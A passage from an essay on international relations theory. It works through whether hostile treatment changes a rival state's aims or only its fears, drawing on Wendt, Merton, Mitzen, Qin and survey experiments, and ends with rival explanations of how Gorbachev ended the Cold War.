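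Suppose first that B's type is fixed, either predatory or merely afraid, so that only A's opinion of B changes as they interact. A initially thinks the probability that B is predatory is 0.2. A predatory B would build up with probability 0.9, and a B that is merely afraid would do so with probability 0.4. The chance that B is predatory and builds up is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the chance that B is afraid and builds up is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. After seeing a build-up, A should raise its probability that B is predatory to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.32) = 0.36. If B builds up twice more, and each build-up is as informative as the first, the probability rises to 0.56 and then to 0.74.

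The result depends heavily on how likely a frightened B is to arm, and A's own threats affect that likelihood. If those threats raise it from 0.4 to 0.8, the same build-up raises A's estimate only from 0.20 to 0.22. A government that forgets how alarming it has been will treat weak evidence as strong, which is one way misperception can drive a spiral.

Now suppose that B's aims can change. Let B's goodwill towards A run from −1, complete hostility, to 1, complete friendship, and let it start at 0.2. In each round it moves a quarter of the way towards the treatment B receives:

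new goodwill = old goodwill + ¼ × (treatment − old goodwill)

If A treats B as an outright enemy, the treatment is −1. B's goodwill falls from 0.2 to 0.2 + ¼ × (−1.2) = −0.10 after one round, −0.33 after two, and −0.49 after three.

| | A's estimate that B is predatory, if types are fixed | B's goodwill in a pure spiral | B's goodwill if treatment changes aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
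| After one round | 0.36 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| After two rounds | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.33 |
| After three rounds | 0.74 | 0.20 | −0.49 |

The first column shows a probability A assigns, and the other two measure B's attitude. In the pure spiral, B becomes more and more afraid, but its underlying goodwill does not change.

If A then stops threatening B and treats it neutrally for a round, B in the spiral should become less afraid and lose its reason to arm. But if A's treatment has changed B's aims, one neutral round raises B's goodwill only from −0.49 to −0.37. Even if A treated B as a close friend, with a treatment of 1, B's goodwill would take three rounds to rise above its starting point.

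The choice of a quarter is arbitrary, and a state that depends heavily on A's good opinion might need a larger fraction. If the fraction were zero, B's goodwill would never change and B would have a fixed type, which is why Wendt can call the game theorists' model a special case of his own. The formula also gives kindness and cruelty equal weight, which is probably too optimistic.

### Whether hostility outlasts the threat

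Hostility that continues after the threat has gone distinguishes a change of aims from a spiral. But fear also takes time to fade, because a state that has lived under threat for years may not believe the danger is over. Continued arming is therefore poor evidence of changed aims. Better evidence would be a state harming its rival when it has nothing to fear, or turning down a safe gain because the rival would gain as well.

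Psychologists tested something like this in the 2013 version of the button game, where attacks became rare once the attacker had nothing to fear. But the players were strangers, so the result does not show what fear might become between states that have threatened each other for decades.

A state that stays hostile after the threat to it has gone may have been changed by bad treatment, or it may have been predatory from the start. Deciding which explanation is right requires knowing what the state wanted before the bad treatment began, and whether better treatment gradually softens it. If the state seemed friendly at first, a sceptic can reply that it was predatory all along and was only waiting until it was strong enough. Private records from the early period could show whether the sceptic is right, but governments usually keep them closed for decades, so officials facing a live rivalry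 have to decide without them.

### Intentions that do not yet exist

In all three explanations, a state wants something definite at any given time, even if treatment by others later changes what it wants. Wendt has since come to doubt this about people. His *Quantum Mind and Social Science* (2015) argues that a person's intentions may be indeterminate until the person acts on them. The book develops at length a position he first set out in a reply to critics in *Constructivism and International Relations* (2006), edited by Guzzini and Leander.

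The idea comes from quantum physics. Before anyone measures a particle's position, its "wave function" gives only the probabilities of finding it in various places. In the interpretation Wendt adopts, the particle has no definite position until the measurement "collapses" the wave function to a single result. He suggests that human beings are "walking wave functions" and means this literally, although he writes that he does not know whether the conjecture is right.

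His evidence comes mostly from psychologists who use the mathematics of quantum theory to predict people's choices. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, students could play a gamble twice, with an even chance each time of winning $200 or losing $100. Among students who knew they had won the first round, 69 percent chose to play again, as did 59 percent of those who knew they had lost. Only 36 percent of those who did not know the result chose to play again. If each student had a settled preference for each case, the last figure should have fallen between the other two. The quantum models produce such results by letting the two possibilities interfere with each other, as the two possible paths of a particle do in physics.

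Wendt also cites experiments in which people choose one of two gambles but offer to pay more for the other. He infers that people often construct their preferences as they choose. On this view, a player in a game may not know even its own type, because that type does not yet exist.

Busemeyer and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2009), in *An Exploration of Type Indeterminacy in Strategic Decision-making*, worked out when the difference would matter in a simple two-player game. If the players move once and at the same time, indeterminate types lead to the same predictions as fixed ones. The predictions differ when the players can first exchange promises without giving anything up. In the example, these promises have no effect on players with fixed types, but they can change how players with indeterminate types later behave. Talk alone could then help settle what the parties want. Busemeyer and Lambert-Mogiliansky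 derived this possibility mathematically, without observations of governments.

If this held for states, a government would sometimes be wrong to search for a rival's true intentions, because the rival would not have formed any yet. A government that found nothing might then suspect secrecy, as Rosato would. But Wendt calls his 2015 book "all philosophy" and only promises a later volume on international relations. As Fiammenghi points out, he has also given up the view that states are persons and now compares them to holograms. Extending the idea of unformed intentions from people to states is therefore not simple.

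Critics have attacked both the physics and the psychology in Wendt's argument. Stephen DeCanio, in *What Is It Like to be a Social Scientist?* (2017), objects that quantum events are random whereas people act for reasons, and that it is unwise to base social science on theories that physicists keep revising and interpret in different ways. According to *The eternal quest*, another critique, Wendt must rule out versions of quantum theory without wave function collapse before he can make collapse his main explanation. *Entangling the social* rejects his view that all physical things have some trace of consciousness, and argues that the psychological findings are much more limited than he recognises.

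These objections seem strong, but they don't rule out a more modest claim. A government may not have decided whether it would fight over a particular island, and its rival's actions may affect the decision. Ordinary indecision is enough to explain this. The experiments on choice likewise suggest that people often work out what they want only when someone asks them, whatever is happening inside their brains.

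### Relations before states

The Chinese scholar Qin Yaqing also goes further than Wendt did in 1999, but with a different argument. Wendt's thought experiment begins with two actors who exist separately and then meet. In *A Relational Theory of World Politics*, Qin (2018) draws on Chinese philosophical traditions to argue that relations should come first. In an earlier article with the same title, Qin (2016) described world politics as made up of ongoing relations, and states as "actors-in-relations". He thinks mainstream Western theories start from the rational individual because Western culture does, and that a theorist from a different culture may reasonably start somewhere else.

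On this view, states have never had aims without also having relations, so there is no answer to the question of what a government wanted before others influenced it. The approach also discourages studying a single pair of states in isolation, because a government's aims towards one neighbour will depend on its dealings with all the others. Qin's method of reasoning, the zhongyong dialectic, takes its name from the Confucian doctrine of the mean. Yang's (2019) review of the book describes it as a logic of "both/and" in place of "either/or". Someone who reasons this way would not expect a rival to be either predatory or benign, and would be less surprised if it were both a competitor and a partner.

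This is an attractive description of how governments deal with each other, but it makes the causal claim harder to test. If relations partly make a state what it is, a researcher cannot easily treat them as an outside cause and measure their effect. Qin could answer that relations change, so the researcher can still compare a state's aims before and after a relationship improves or breaks down. Wendt's causal claim requires much the same comparison.

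*Relationalisms Unpacked*, a critique of Qin's theory, finds that he underuses his own starting point. It attributes this to his wish to help outsiders interpret Chinese conduct correctly, which leads him to read Chinese practice back into the theory. As a result, the theory concentrates on what actors do and underestimates power that works impersonally and without open conflict. In *The Zhongyong Dialectic*, Qin (2024) responded to critics who see tensions in his theory and identified the relationship between domination and subordination as part of the question underlying them. The criticism also matters for Wendt's account. If domination can shape what the weaker state wants even when nobody treats it as an enemy, a record of how the two states behaved towards each other would miss part of the cause.

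## How enmity confirms itself and lasts

A government that treats another state as an enemy often meets hostile behaviour in return, which it can then cite as proof that it was right. The sociologist Merton (1948) named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He was writing mainly about racial prejudice, but he also mentioned war, and later writers on international relations took up the idea.

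### What makes a prophecy self-fulfilling

Merton started from a sentence by an earlier sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton called it the Thomas theorem and illustrated it with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing. One Wednesday a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors, and some of them queue to withdraw their money. The queue alarms others, who join it, and within two days the bank really is insolvent.

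Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, and that new behaviour makes the belief true. A forecast that was right from the start does not count, and neither does a false one that comes true by coincidence. Predictions about Halley's comet cannot be self-fulfilling because they have no effect on its orbit.

In Merton's example about war, two nations become convinced they will have to fight. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own, stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps bring it about. Merton says a "reign of error" follows, because those who predicted the war will cite the outcome as evidence that they were right all along.

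It is hard to show that such a belief was false at first. We know the bank in Merton's example was sound only because he invented it. (*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter on the concept, calls the bank run a fictitious parable.) Merton had a real test for his main subject. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Merton replied that exclusion had left many of them with few other jobs, and that Black strikebreakers had almost disappeared from the industries whose unions had since admitted Black workers. A government could test its beliefs about a rival in the same way, by changing how it treats the rival and watching what happens. But if the rival is a real aggressor, the test may be very dangerous.

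Fear alone can fulfil the prediction that a rival will arm against us, as in a spiral, but the belief that the rival wants to destroy us becomes true only if its aims change. People can easily slide from the first belief, about behaviour, to the second, about aims, because a rival's new missiles look like evidence for both.

Merton noted in passing that some prophecies defeat themselves. If a warning of invasion leads a country to fortify its border, and the fortifications deter the invader, the warning has prevented what it predicted. When a predicted war doesn't happen, people may therefore be unable to tell whether the warning was mistaken or helped prevent the war.

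### Enemies and rivals

Wendt defines an enemy more narrowly than most people do. One state regards another as an enemy if it believes the other does not accept its right to exist as an independent actor, and so will not willingly limit its violence. It regards the other as a rival if it believes the other accepts this right but may still use force to change its behaviour or take some of its territory. By this standard Britain and Argentina were rivals in the Falklands War, since neither was trying to abolish the other.

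Wendt gives four effects of seeing another state as an enemy:

- The state tries to conquer or destroy the other, or at least acts as if it wanted to, even if it would prefer to be left alone.
- It plans for the worst case instead of the likeliest one and gives little weight to the future, so it is less likely to return a friendly gesture.
- It pays close attention to relative military strength. It thinks it already knows what the other intends, and it expects an attack as soon as the other could win.
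- If war comes, it fights without restraint, and if war seems certain it may strike first.

The role of enemy is the same on both sides, unlike most social roles, which come in differing pairs such as teacher and student or master and slave. A state that prepares to fight without limits gives its opponent good reason to think it rejects the opponent's right to exist. The opponent then prepares in the same way, which confirms the first state's fears. Wendt therefore calls power politics a self-fulfilling prophecy, although he adds that it is not the only cause of conflict. If two states really want to conquer each other, their power politics is a result of their hostility as well as a cause of it.

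At first, one state may see another as a rival, while the second sees the first as an enemy and takes its restraint for weakness. Wendt suggests that Hitler's reaction to the Munich agreement was perhaps an example, and expects such a mismatch to turn quickly into enmity on both sides.

Wendt also accepts that some enemies are real. The Nazis threatened the existence of the Jews, but the threat the Nazis saw in the Jews was imaginary, a "chimera" in Wendt's word. In both cases, the belief that the other side was an enemy had real consequences. But Merton's first condition requires a false belief, so a government facing a real enemy is not caught in a self-fulfilling prophecy, even if its situation looks like one from the outside.

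Evidence of good behaviour may do little to correct a false belief, because people can read the same act in opposite ways. Merton observed that Americans admired Abraham Lincoln for working late, but saw unfair competition when Jewish or Japanese Americans worked the same hours. A government that is sure another state is its enemy can likewise treat that state's new weapons as a threat and its disarmament as a trick.

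Wendt's four effects all concern what a state does, and a state could show all four while still wanting only safety. They explain how enmity confirms beliefs about the other side's conduct, but they do not establish that any state's aims have changed.

### When enmity becomes the rule

Wendt names three "cultures of anarchy" after philosophers. States regard each other as enemies in a Hobbesian culture, as rivals in a Lockean culture, and as friends in a Kantian culture. Friends settle disputes without violence and defend each other against outsiders. Wendt uses "culture" to mean only knowledge that states share, which may be the knowledge that they are enemies. He thinks other theorists are wrong to assume that shared ideas always bring cooperation.

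Wendt expects a Hobbesian system to produce frequent, unlimited wars. Strong states swallow weak ones, the survivors try to balance each other's power, and few can stay neutral. In a Lockean system states still fight, but they seldom try to eliminate each other, and a state can be neutral if it settles its disputes. Wendt thinks the modern world has mostly been Lockean, with lapses under Napoleon and Hitler. As evidence he points to Singapore and Monaco, which flourish although they are weaker, relative to their neighbours, than the Aztecs and Incas were. He also cites David Strang's finding that, since 1415, states that European powers recognised as sovereign have survived at a much higher rate than those they did not. Part of the difference may be due to Europeans' tendency to recognise states that were already hard to conquer, but that can hardly explain Monaco's survival.

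A system reaches a tipping point and becomes Hobbesian when so many states treat each other as enemies that each expects enmity from any other state, whatever it knows about that particular one. Enmity is then a property of the system, and it continues even as individual states come and go.

The button game from the experiments on first strikes can illustrate this, although Wendt does not use it. In the 2017 version, striking first paid only if the chance of the other player striking was above one third. Suppose many people play repeatedly, with changing partners, and adjust their choices to what they have seen. If 40 percent of them strike, a player earns 820 yen on average by striking and 800 by waiting, so more people will strike next time. If 30 percent strike, a player earns 840 yen by striking and 850 by waiting, so fewer will. The first group drifts towards universal attack and the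 second towards peace, although they started with similar strike rates and no player in either group dislikes another.

The tipping point applies to systems of many states, and two states can be enemies in a world that is otherwise Lockean. Wendt's example is North and South Korea. In 1999 he thought it would be "crazy" for almost any other pair of states to see each other as enemies.

Wendt also calls culture in general a self-fulfilling prophecy, using the term more loosely than Merton, who required the belief to be false at first. In Wendt's example of a traffic light, drivers who share the belief that red means stop will stop at red, which confirms the belief. He describes the Cold War in the same way. Once the United States and the Soviet Union shared the belief that they were enemies, each acted on it and gave the other more reason to hold it. This helps explain why the hostility lasted,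 but the explanation would work just as well if the original belief had been correct, so evidence that a rivalry sustains itself does not show that a mistake started it.

### Force, price and legitimacy

Wendt considers three explanations for why the United States doesn't conquer the Bahamas. The first is that somebody would stop it, but probably nobody could. The second is that conquest would cost more than it was worth. This is probably true, but Wendt doubts that American officials have ever done the calculation. He prefers the third explanation, that they accept the Bahamas' right to exist, so the question never comes up.

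The three answers correspond to what he calls degrees of internalisation, or how deeply a state has accepted a norm or role. At the first degree, a state complies because others force it to. At the second, it complies because doing so serves its interests. At the third, it regards the norm as legitimate and the role as part of its identity. A state can internalise enmity to the third degree too. The three degrees may look the same from the outside while the pressure lasts, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when the pressure ends.

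A state at the first degree behaves like an enemy only because it would otherwise be in danger. If it wants only safety, it should stop once it realises that the danger has passed. But Wendt points out that would-be conquerors can be at the first degree too. They would like their victims to surrender, and they practise power politics only because the victims fight back. If other states relax the pressure on such a conqueror, it will take what it originally wanted.

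At the second degree, a state has some choice about whether to be hostile, and it stays hostile because this serves its other interests. Its officials justify their actions by appealing to what everyone knows, for instance that if they had not seized a territory, somebody else would have. Such a state may stay hostile after the threat fades, but it should change course when hostility starts to harm its interests more than it helps them. Wendt expects any Hobbesian culture that survives for more than a short time to reach at least this degree, because a state that ignored the rules might not last long.

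At the third degree, the state values the struggle for its own sake, so its hostility should outlast both the threat and the benefits. This seems paradoxical, since a state that destroyed its enemy would lose something it had come to need. Wendt answers that wanting to conquer a state differs from wanting it as an enemy, and that the second desire can develop only where neither side is strong enough to destroy the other. He mentions the view that American foreign policy drifted after the Cold War because the country had lost the enemy by which it defined itself.

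He suggests three ways a state could come to need an enemy. Arms manufacturers and military services profit from an arms race and lobby to keep it going. Leaders may use foreign dangers to hold a nation together, and citizens may think better of their own country by comparing it with a hated one. Finally, he borrows from the psychoanalyst Melanie Klein the idea that people project feelings they cannot accept in themselves, such as rage, onto someone else and then attack those feelings in that person. He offers this last suggestion tentatively.

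The lobbying argument doesn't seem to belong at the third degree. A firm that sells missiles has an ordinary interest in selling more of them, and it would presumably make something else if the orders stopped paying. The national unity argument has a similar problem when applied to leaders, who could be using the enemy cynically. It comes closer to what Wendt needs when applied to citizens who would feel they had lost part of themselves if the enemy disappeared.

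Wendt treats how hostile a system is and how deeply states hold the ideas behind that hostility as separate questions. He concludes that a hostile culture should be fairly easy to escape if shared ideas matter as little as realists say, but hard to escape if those ideas have become part of how states see themselves. This contradicts the common assumption that realists must be pessimistic about change and constructivists optimistic.

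### Attachment to a rivalry

In *Ontological Security in World Politics*, Mitzen (2006) gives a fuller account of how a state could come to depend on an enemy. Ontological security, a term she takes mainly from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, is security of the self rather than the body. People have it when they feel that they are the same person from day to day and know how to act.

Mitzen's argument begins with individuals. Nobody can weigh every possible danger at once, so people rely on routines that settle most questions in advance. Many of these routines involve other people. People grow attached to their routines, even harmful ones, because they would not know how to go on without them. Mitzen imagines an aspiring actor who waits tables. His auditions go badly and everyone treats him as a waiter. After ten years, the breakthrough role no longer seems essential to him.

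Mitzen then applies this to a security dilemma. Two states each want only safety, but neither is sure about the other, so both arm and refuse to cooperate. After many rounds they still know little about each other's motives, since a frightened state and a greedy one might have behaved the same way. But each has learned what the other will do, so it can plan. Each still thinks of itself as peaceful, while the other treats it as a likely aggressor. Mitzen argues that, like the waiter, each state gradually takes on the role that the other recognises. Both become what she calls competitors, which are always ready to fight over any issue. She thinks they are then no longer in a security dilemma, because on some level they prefer conflict to cooperation.

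In Mitzen's view, conflict itself gives states certainty, and they may not want to give it up. This reverses the usual explanation, given by realists, that states stay in conflict because they are uncertain about each other and cannot find a way out. Her account also goes further than Jervis's version of the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which treating a state as greedy eventually makes it greedy. She thinks the state that treats the other as greedy changes as well.

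If she is right, the costly signals Kydd described will often fail between old enemies, because a state rigidly attached to its routines cannot take in evidence that contradicts them. Yoder and Haynes did find that signals worked less well in the laboratory than theory predicts, but their players had no long rivalry to be attached to, so that result probably has a simpler cause.

Mitzen does not think that every rivalry reaches this point, because some states hold their routines flexibly and can still learn. She expects states that are rigidly attached to a rivalry not to debate the other side's motives or look for ways out. This test is useful because officials often hold such debates in public. A country whose experts still argue about what its rival wants is probably not rigidly attached to the rivalry, however hostile its policy.

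The evidence for the theory is thin. Mitzen illustrates it with the later Cold War and the Israeli–Palestinian peace process that began at Oslo in the 1990s, but she says these cases do not test it. In her reading, the Oslo process relied on small steps to build confidence and failed partly because neither side had the basic trust needed to learn from them. But the two sides also disagreed about land, which is reason enough for a peace process to fail. Mitzen also accepts that leaders sometimes prolong a conflict for instrumental reasons.

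Many readers will object that states have no psychological needs. The first of Mitzen's three replies is that physical security is just as much a metaphor when people apply it to states. East Germany ceased to exist in 1990 without a single citizen dying, so it is hard to say what its body was. This is a good point against realists, but Mitzen admits that she can't justify treating states as persons by pointing out that others do it too.

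Her second reply is that citizens need a stable identity even if states do not. People draw part of their sense of self from belonging to a distinct nation, and relations with other nations help keep it distinct, so a state will act as if it needed a stable identity too. This seems the most promising of the three replies, but it supports only an attachment to being different from other nations, which does not require an enemy. Norwegians, for example, see themselves as distinct from Swedes without any prospect of war between them.

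Mitzen's third reply is that the assumption explains otherwise puzzling patterns. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and Presidents Kennedy, Nixon and Reagan differed greatly in temperament, but they all responded to Soviet moves with much the same distrust. She infers that something about the state itself sustained this distrust. That may be right, but all four also faced a heavily armed Soviet Union with a hostile ideology, which a realist would have expected them to distrust.

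### Survey experiments in China and the United States

Surveys provide more direct evidence about how hostile beliefs persist. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran paired survey experiments with the public in China and the United States. They tested whether ordinary people think as the security dilemma requires, seeing their own country's military steps as defensive and overlooking how threatening those steps look to the other side. They found evidence of this thinking, which was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents.

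They also tested a popular remedy, getting people to consider the situation from the other country's point of view. This changed which policies people preferred, but it often led them to favour escalation over cooperation. A person who imagines how the other government sees things may conclude that it is frightened and needs reassurance, or that it is hostile and about to act. Which conclusion people reach seems to depend on what they already believe. Abbe (2026), a monograph on cultural differences in judgment written for American officials, likewise warns that perspective-taking between the two countries can amplify conflict.

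The result fits Wendt's theory better than it fits the hope that empathy will cure misunderstanding. In Wendt's theory, seeing oneself through another's eyes can make enemies as well as friends. An American who imagines that the Chinese see her as a threat is taking the other's perspective, as Mead described, and may then decide that the United States needs more ships.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tried four other remedies in parallel experiments in the United States and China, first in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, or how each side's fear feeds the other's. Theorists have suggested that each of these should ease the security dilemma, but none easily reduced the sense of threat.

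Bell and Quek take this as evidence that the dilemma is relatively intractable. They may be right, but a survey prompt is a much weaker treatment than years of friendlier conduct by the other government. The earlier experiment with CNN interviews did make Americans less likely to attack a Chinese partner, so attitudes can change, at least briefly and when the stakes are small.

These experiments measured how threatened people felt and which policies they favoured, but not their aims in the sense that matters for Wendt's causal claim. Someone who supports a larger navy after thinking about China's point of view may want the same things as before but expect more trouble. That would be simple learning, which is enough to produce a spiral.

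The respondents were also ordinary citizens, not foreign policymakers, though this may matter less than it seems. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the general public and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups.

Group decision-making may be a bigger complication. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) asked people, either alone or in small groups, to assess how determined a foreign adversary was. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals and revised them less when given new information. This finding bears on enmity only indirectly, because determination is not the same as hostility. But governments make most of their important decisions in groups. If groups are also slow to revise their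 beliefs about what an adversary wants, a state could keep treating another as an enemy long after the evidence had changed, even if its sense of itself didn't depend on having that enemy.

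## How hostile relationships have been changed

Two states might stop being enemies the same way they became enemies, through many small exchanges. Wendt thought something like this had happened in Western Europe after the Second World War. Governments there began to cooperate for selfish reasons, and after four decades they may have come to define their interests partly as European ones.

Wendt saw two limits to this route. It is slow because any change in the relationship is an unintended side effect. It also works only if each state cares mainly about its own gains. Enemies worry that the other side will gain more, so they avoid the vulnerability that comes with cooperating. The habit of cooperation is therefore least likely to develop between enemies, who need it most. For those cases he described a second route, in which one government sets out to change the relationship.

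### Wendt's steps for deliberate change

A state's role depends on how others see it, but no role determines everything a government does, so a government always has some freedom to depart from it. Wendt thinks governments rarely use this freedom. They need a reason to see themselves differently, usually a new situation they cannot handle with their old self-image. They must also expect the rewards of changing roles to be at least as great as the penalties from other states.

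Wendt's example of changing a hostile relationship is the "New Thinking" foreign policy of Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985. Wendt divides the process into four stages.

1. **Old commitments lose their support.** Soviet policy rested on Lenin's theory of imperialism, which held that capitalist and socialist states were bound to be in conflict. Wendt says that agreement on this theory broke down in the 1980s. The Soviet Union could not keep up with the West, its government was losing legitimacy at home, and the West had given assurances that it did not intend to invade.
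2. **The government reviews its own part in the conflict.** It notices that a hostility it had treated as a fact of nature depends on what both sides keep doing. Gorbachev rejected Lenin's theory and, more importantly for Wendt, recognised that aggressive Soviet conduct had helped to keep the Cold War going.
3. **It acts differently.** A change of mind is not enough while the other side still behaves as an enemy. The government therefore uses altercasting and treats its rival as the partner it would like to have. Wendt thinks the fastest method is to make unilateral concessions so large that the rival can hardly refuse to respond. Gorbachev's aim was to take away the West's "excuse" for distrusting his country.
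4. **The other side rewards the change.** If it takes advantage instead, the new policy will soon wither. If it responds in kind often enough, commitments that were tentative at first become expectations that both sides share.

Wendt was unsure how far Gorbachev's New Thinking was a conscious policy, and proposed only to interpret it as if it followed a plan. He also expected resistance in both East and West.

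The first stage of Wendt's account includes economic failure and Western reassurance among the causes, which make up much of what his opponents emphasise. He therefore needs to show only that other causes mattered too.

### Four conditions for a shared identity

In his 1999 book, Wendt named four conditions that could turn rivals into friends: interdependence, common fate, homogeneity and self-restraint. Any of the first three can give states a reason to identify with each other, but self-restraint must also be present.

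States are interdependent when the outcome for each depends on what the other chooses, so enemies can be as interdependent as friends. But if two states keep cooperating, even for selfish reasons, each is acting as if it cared about the other, and Wendt expects them gradually to adopt that attitude. Talking can speed this up. Unlike the programs in Axelrod's computer tournament, which could not communicate, leaders can describe two countries as a "we" before either has done anything for the other. This can help because people sometimes become trustworthy when someone makes clear that he expects it of them.

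Common fate means that something happens to both states as a group, usually because of a third party. The two states need not have any dealings with each other. Native American peoples who had never met suffered the same fate at the hands of Europeans, who treated them all as savages. However, those in danger have to recognise that they share it, which can take a lot of persuasion. In the early nineteenth century the Shawnee leader Tecumseh travelled through the Ohio valley trying to convince other peoples that they faced a common threat. Wendt compares this to the difficulty of getting governments to take global warming seriously.

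Homogeneity, or likeness, seems the weakest of the three. States with similar institutions have less to quarrel about and can more easily see each other as members of one group. But Europe's monarchies were very similar and still fought each other for centuries, and Arab states have shown little unity despite a common language and religion. Wendt adds that groups which become more alike sometimes exaggerate their remaining small differences.

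He deliberately did not make liberal democracy a fifth condition. He thought democracies were likely to meet the four, but he left open whether socialist states, or states following an "Asian Way", could meet them by other means.

The argument is circular, since friendly behaviour is supposed both to produce a shared identity and to result from one. Wendt admits this but thinks it harmless, because states can start behaving well for selfish reasons. That seems right, but it means that outside observers can't tell a developing friendship from a temporary bargain in its early years.

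### Why self-restraint is necessary

A state that identifies with another gives the other's needs some weight alongside its own and relies on the other for part of its protection. It risks being "engulfed", in Wendt's word. The other three conditions increase this risk because they encourage closer ties without making those ties safer. Wendt therefore thinks states will identify with each other only if each believes the other will voluntarily limit its demands.

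Outside constraints can help change a hostile relationship. Nuclear deterrence or weapons that favour the defender may keep two states from attacking each other, and Wendt accepts that such constraints can help trust to begin. But a state that holds back only because it must may be looking for a way round the constraint, so its neighbours have to keep watching in case it finds one.

Wendt suggests three ways states learn that another state will restrain itself. They may watch it follow the rules for years without complaint. They may see how it conducts its domestic politics, since democracies seem inclined to settle disputes with one another peacefully. Or it may bind itself, visibly giving something up without asking for a particular favour in return. Self-binding suits hostile relationships best because it can begin before there is any trust. His examples include the Soviet withdrawals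 from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe, the limits that post-war Germany and Japan placed on using force abroad, and Ukraine's decision to give up its nuclear weapons.

In the last example, Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, but it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Wendt had said that self-binding makes sense only for a state that does not expect to be badly hurt, so the state must usually lower its estimate of the danger first. A government can get that estimate wrong. Wendt also thought that self-binding would not last unless others eventually reciprocated, so the Ukrainian case does not refute him, but it shows how much a state may lose while it waits to see whether they will.

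### What Gorbachev did, and in what order

Gorbachev's first large gesture failed. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and after about eighteen months the Soviet Union resumed. This is roughly what Wendt's fourth stage predicts when the other side doesn't reward an initiative.

At the Soviet Communist Party congress of early 1986, Gorbachev said that security between the two superpowers could only be mutual. That December he released the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the country's best-known dissident, from internal exile. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that any deal on intermediate-range missiles must also limit American missile defences, which opened the way to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. The treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles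 with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors in to verify this.

The steps that were hardest to reverse came last. Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan in May 1988 and had all left by February 1989. On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men within two years, whatever the West did, and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, and in 1990 he accepted a united Germany inside NATO.

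American opinion moved before many of these steps. At his first news conference as president, in 1981, Ronald Reagan said Soviet leaders reserved the right "to commit any crime, to lie, to cheat". In Moscow in May 1988, he said his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another time. The Soviet army was then only starting to leave Afghanistan, and Gorbachev had not yet announced the troop cuts. The INF Treaty had clearly mattered, but so had changes inside the Soviet Union. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later recalled that Sakharov's release had impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. Freeing a dissident gives a rival no military advantage, so even a very suspicious government can do it safely. Sakharov's release was also informative because the Cold War was partly a dispute about how governments should treat their citizens.

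### Decline, signals or new aims

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, acknowledge that the end of the Cold War greatly strengthened constructivism, but they argue that the Soviet Union retreated because of material pressure. Western firms were spreading production across many countries, and the Soviet bloc, cut off from this, was falling further behind and finding its rivalry with the West harder to afford. Brooks and Wohlforth believe these pressures also produced the new ideas, and conclude that the ideas therefore do not explain the retreat.

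Kydd (2000) applied his theory of costly signals to the same events. In his account, Gorbachev already wanted only security but had to convince the Americans of this. He did so by making concessions that an expansionist leader would have refused. In later work, Kydd treats the INF Treaty as the first significant signal.

All three accounts expect Soviet concessions and warmer relations, so those facts cannot decide between them. They differ on other points.

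| | Decline forced the change | Signals revealed existing aims | Interaction changed aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet aims | The same, but now too expensive | Already peaceful when the signals began | Altered by dealings with the West |
| Who supports retreat | Most officials who know the figures, including hard-liners | Leaders who want only security | Those who have rethought the Soviet role |
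| Concessions that save little money | Few, unless they bring aid or trade | Many, if an aggressor would refuse them | Many, if they change the relationship |
| If the economy recovers | Old ambitions return | Aims stay the same until leaders change | New aims last if the West has rewarded them |

There is good evidence of the pressure. In 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that another round of the arms race would be beyond the country's capabilities and that it would lose. But a state can respond to such pressure in more than one way. A review in American Affairs of a history by Vladislav Zubok describes a Soviet Union with serious problems but no restless population. Zubok argues that Gorbachev's reforms, rather than the problems they were meant to fix, brought the system down. A different leader might have quietly trimmed the military budget, kept control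 of Eastern Europe and kept the system going for years.

The hard-liners' preferences therefore matter, because if officials who disliked New Thinking also favoured retreat, the new ideas probably had little effect. Brooks and Wohlforth returned to this question in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, their reply to critics. The career of Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, gives some support to both sides. He was no liberal, yet he helped negotiate deep cuts in nuclear weapons. But he left his post on the day Gorbachev announced the unilateral troop cuts. English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objects that an account based on decline leaves out the influence of the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev.

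The INF Treaty is hard to explain by Soviet decline because intermediate-range missiles took up only a small part of Soviet military spending, whereas cutting half a million troops promised real savings. Brooks and Wohlforth could answer that the Soviet Union accepted the treaty to calm relations, which would permit larger savings later. That is plausible, but it would mean the treaty was a signal, as Kydd says it was.

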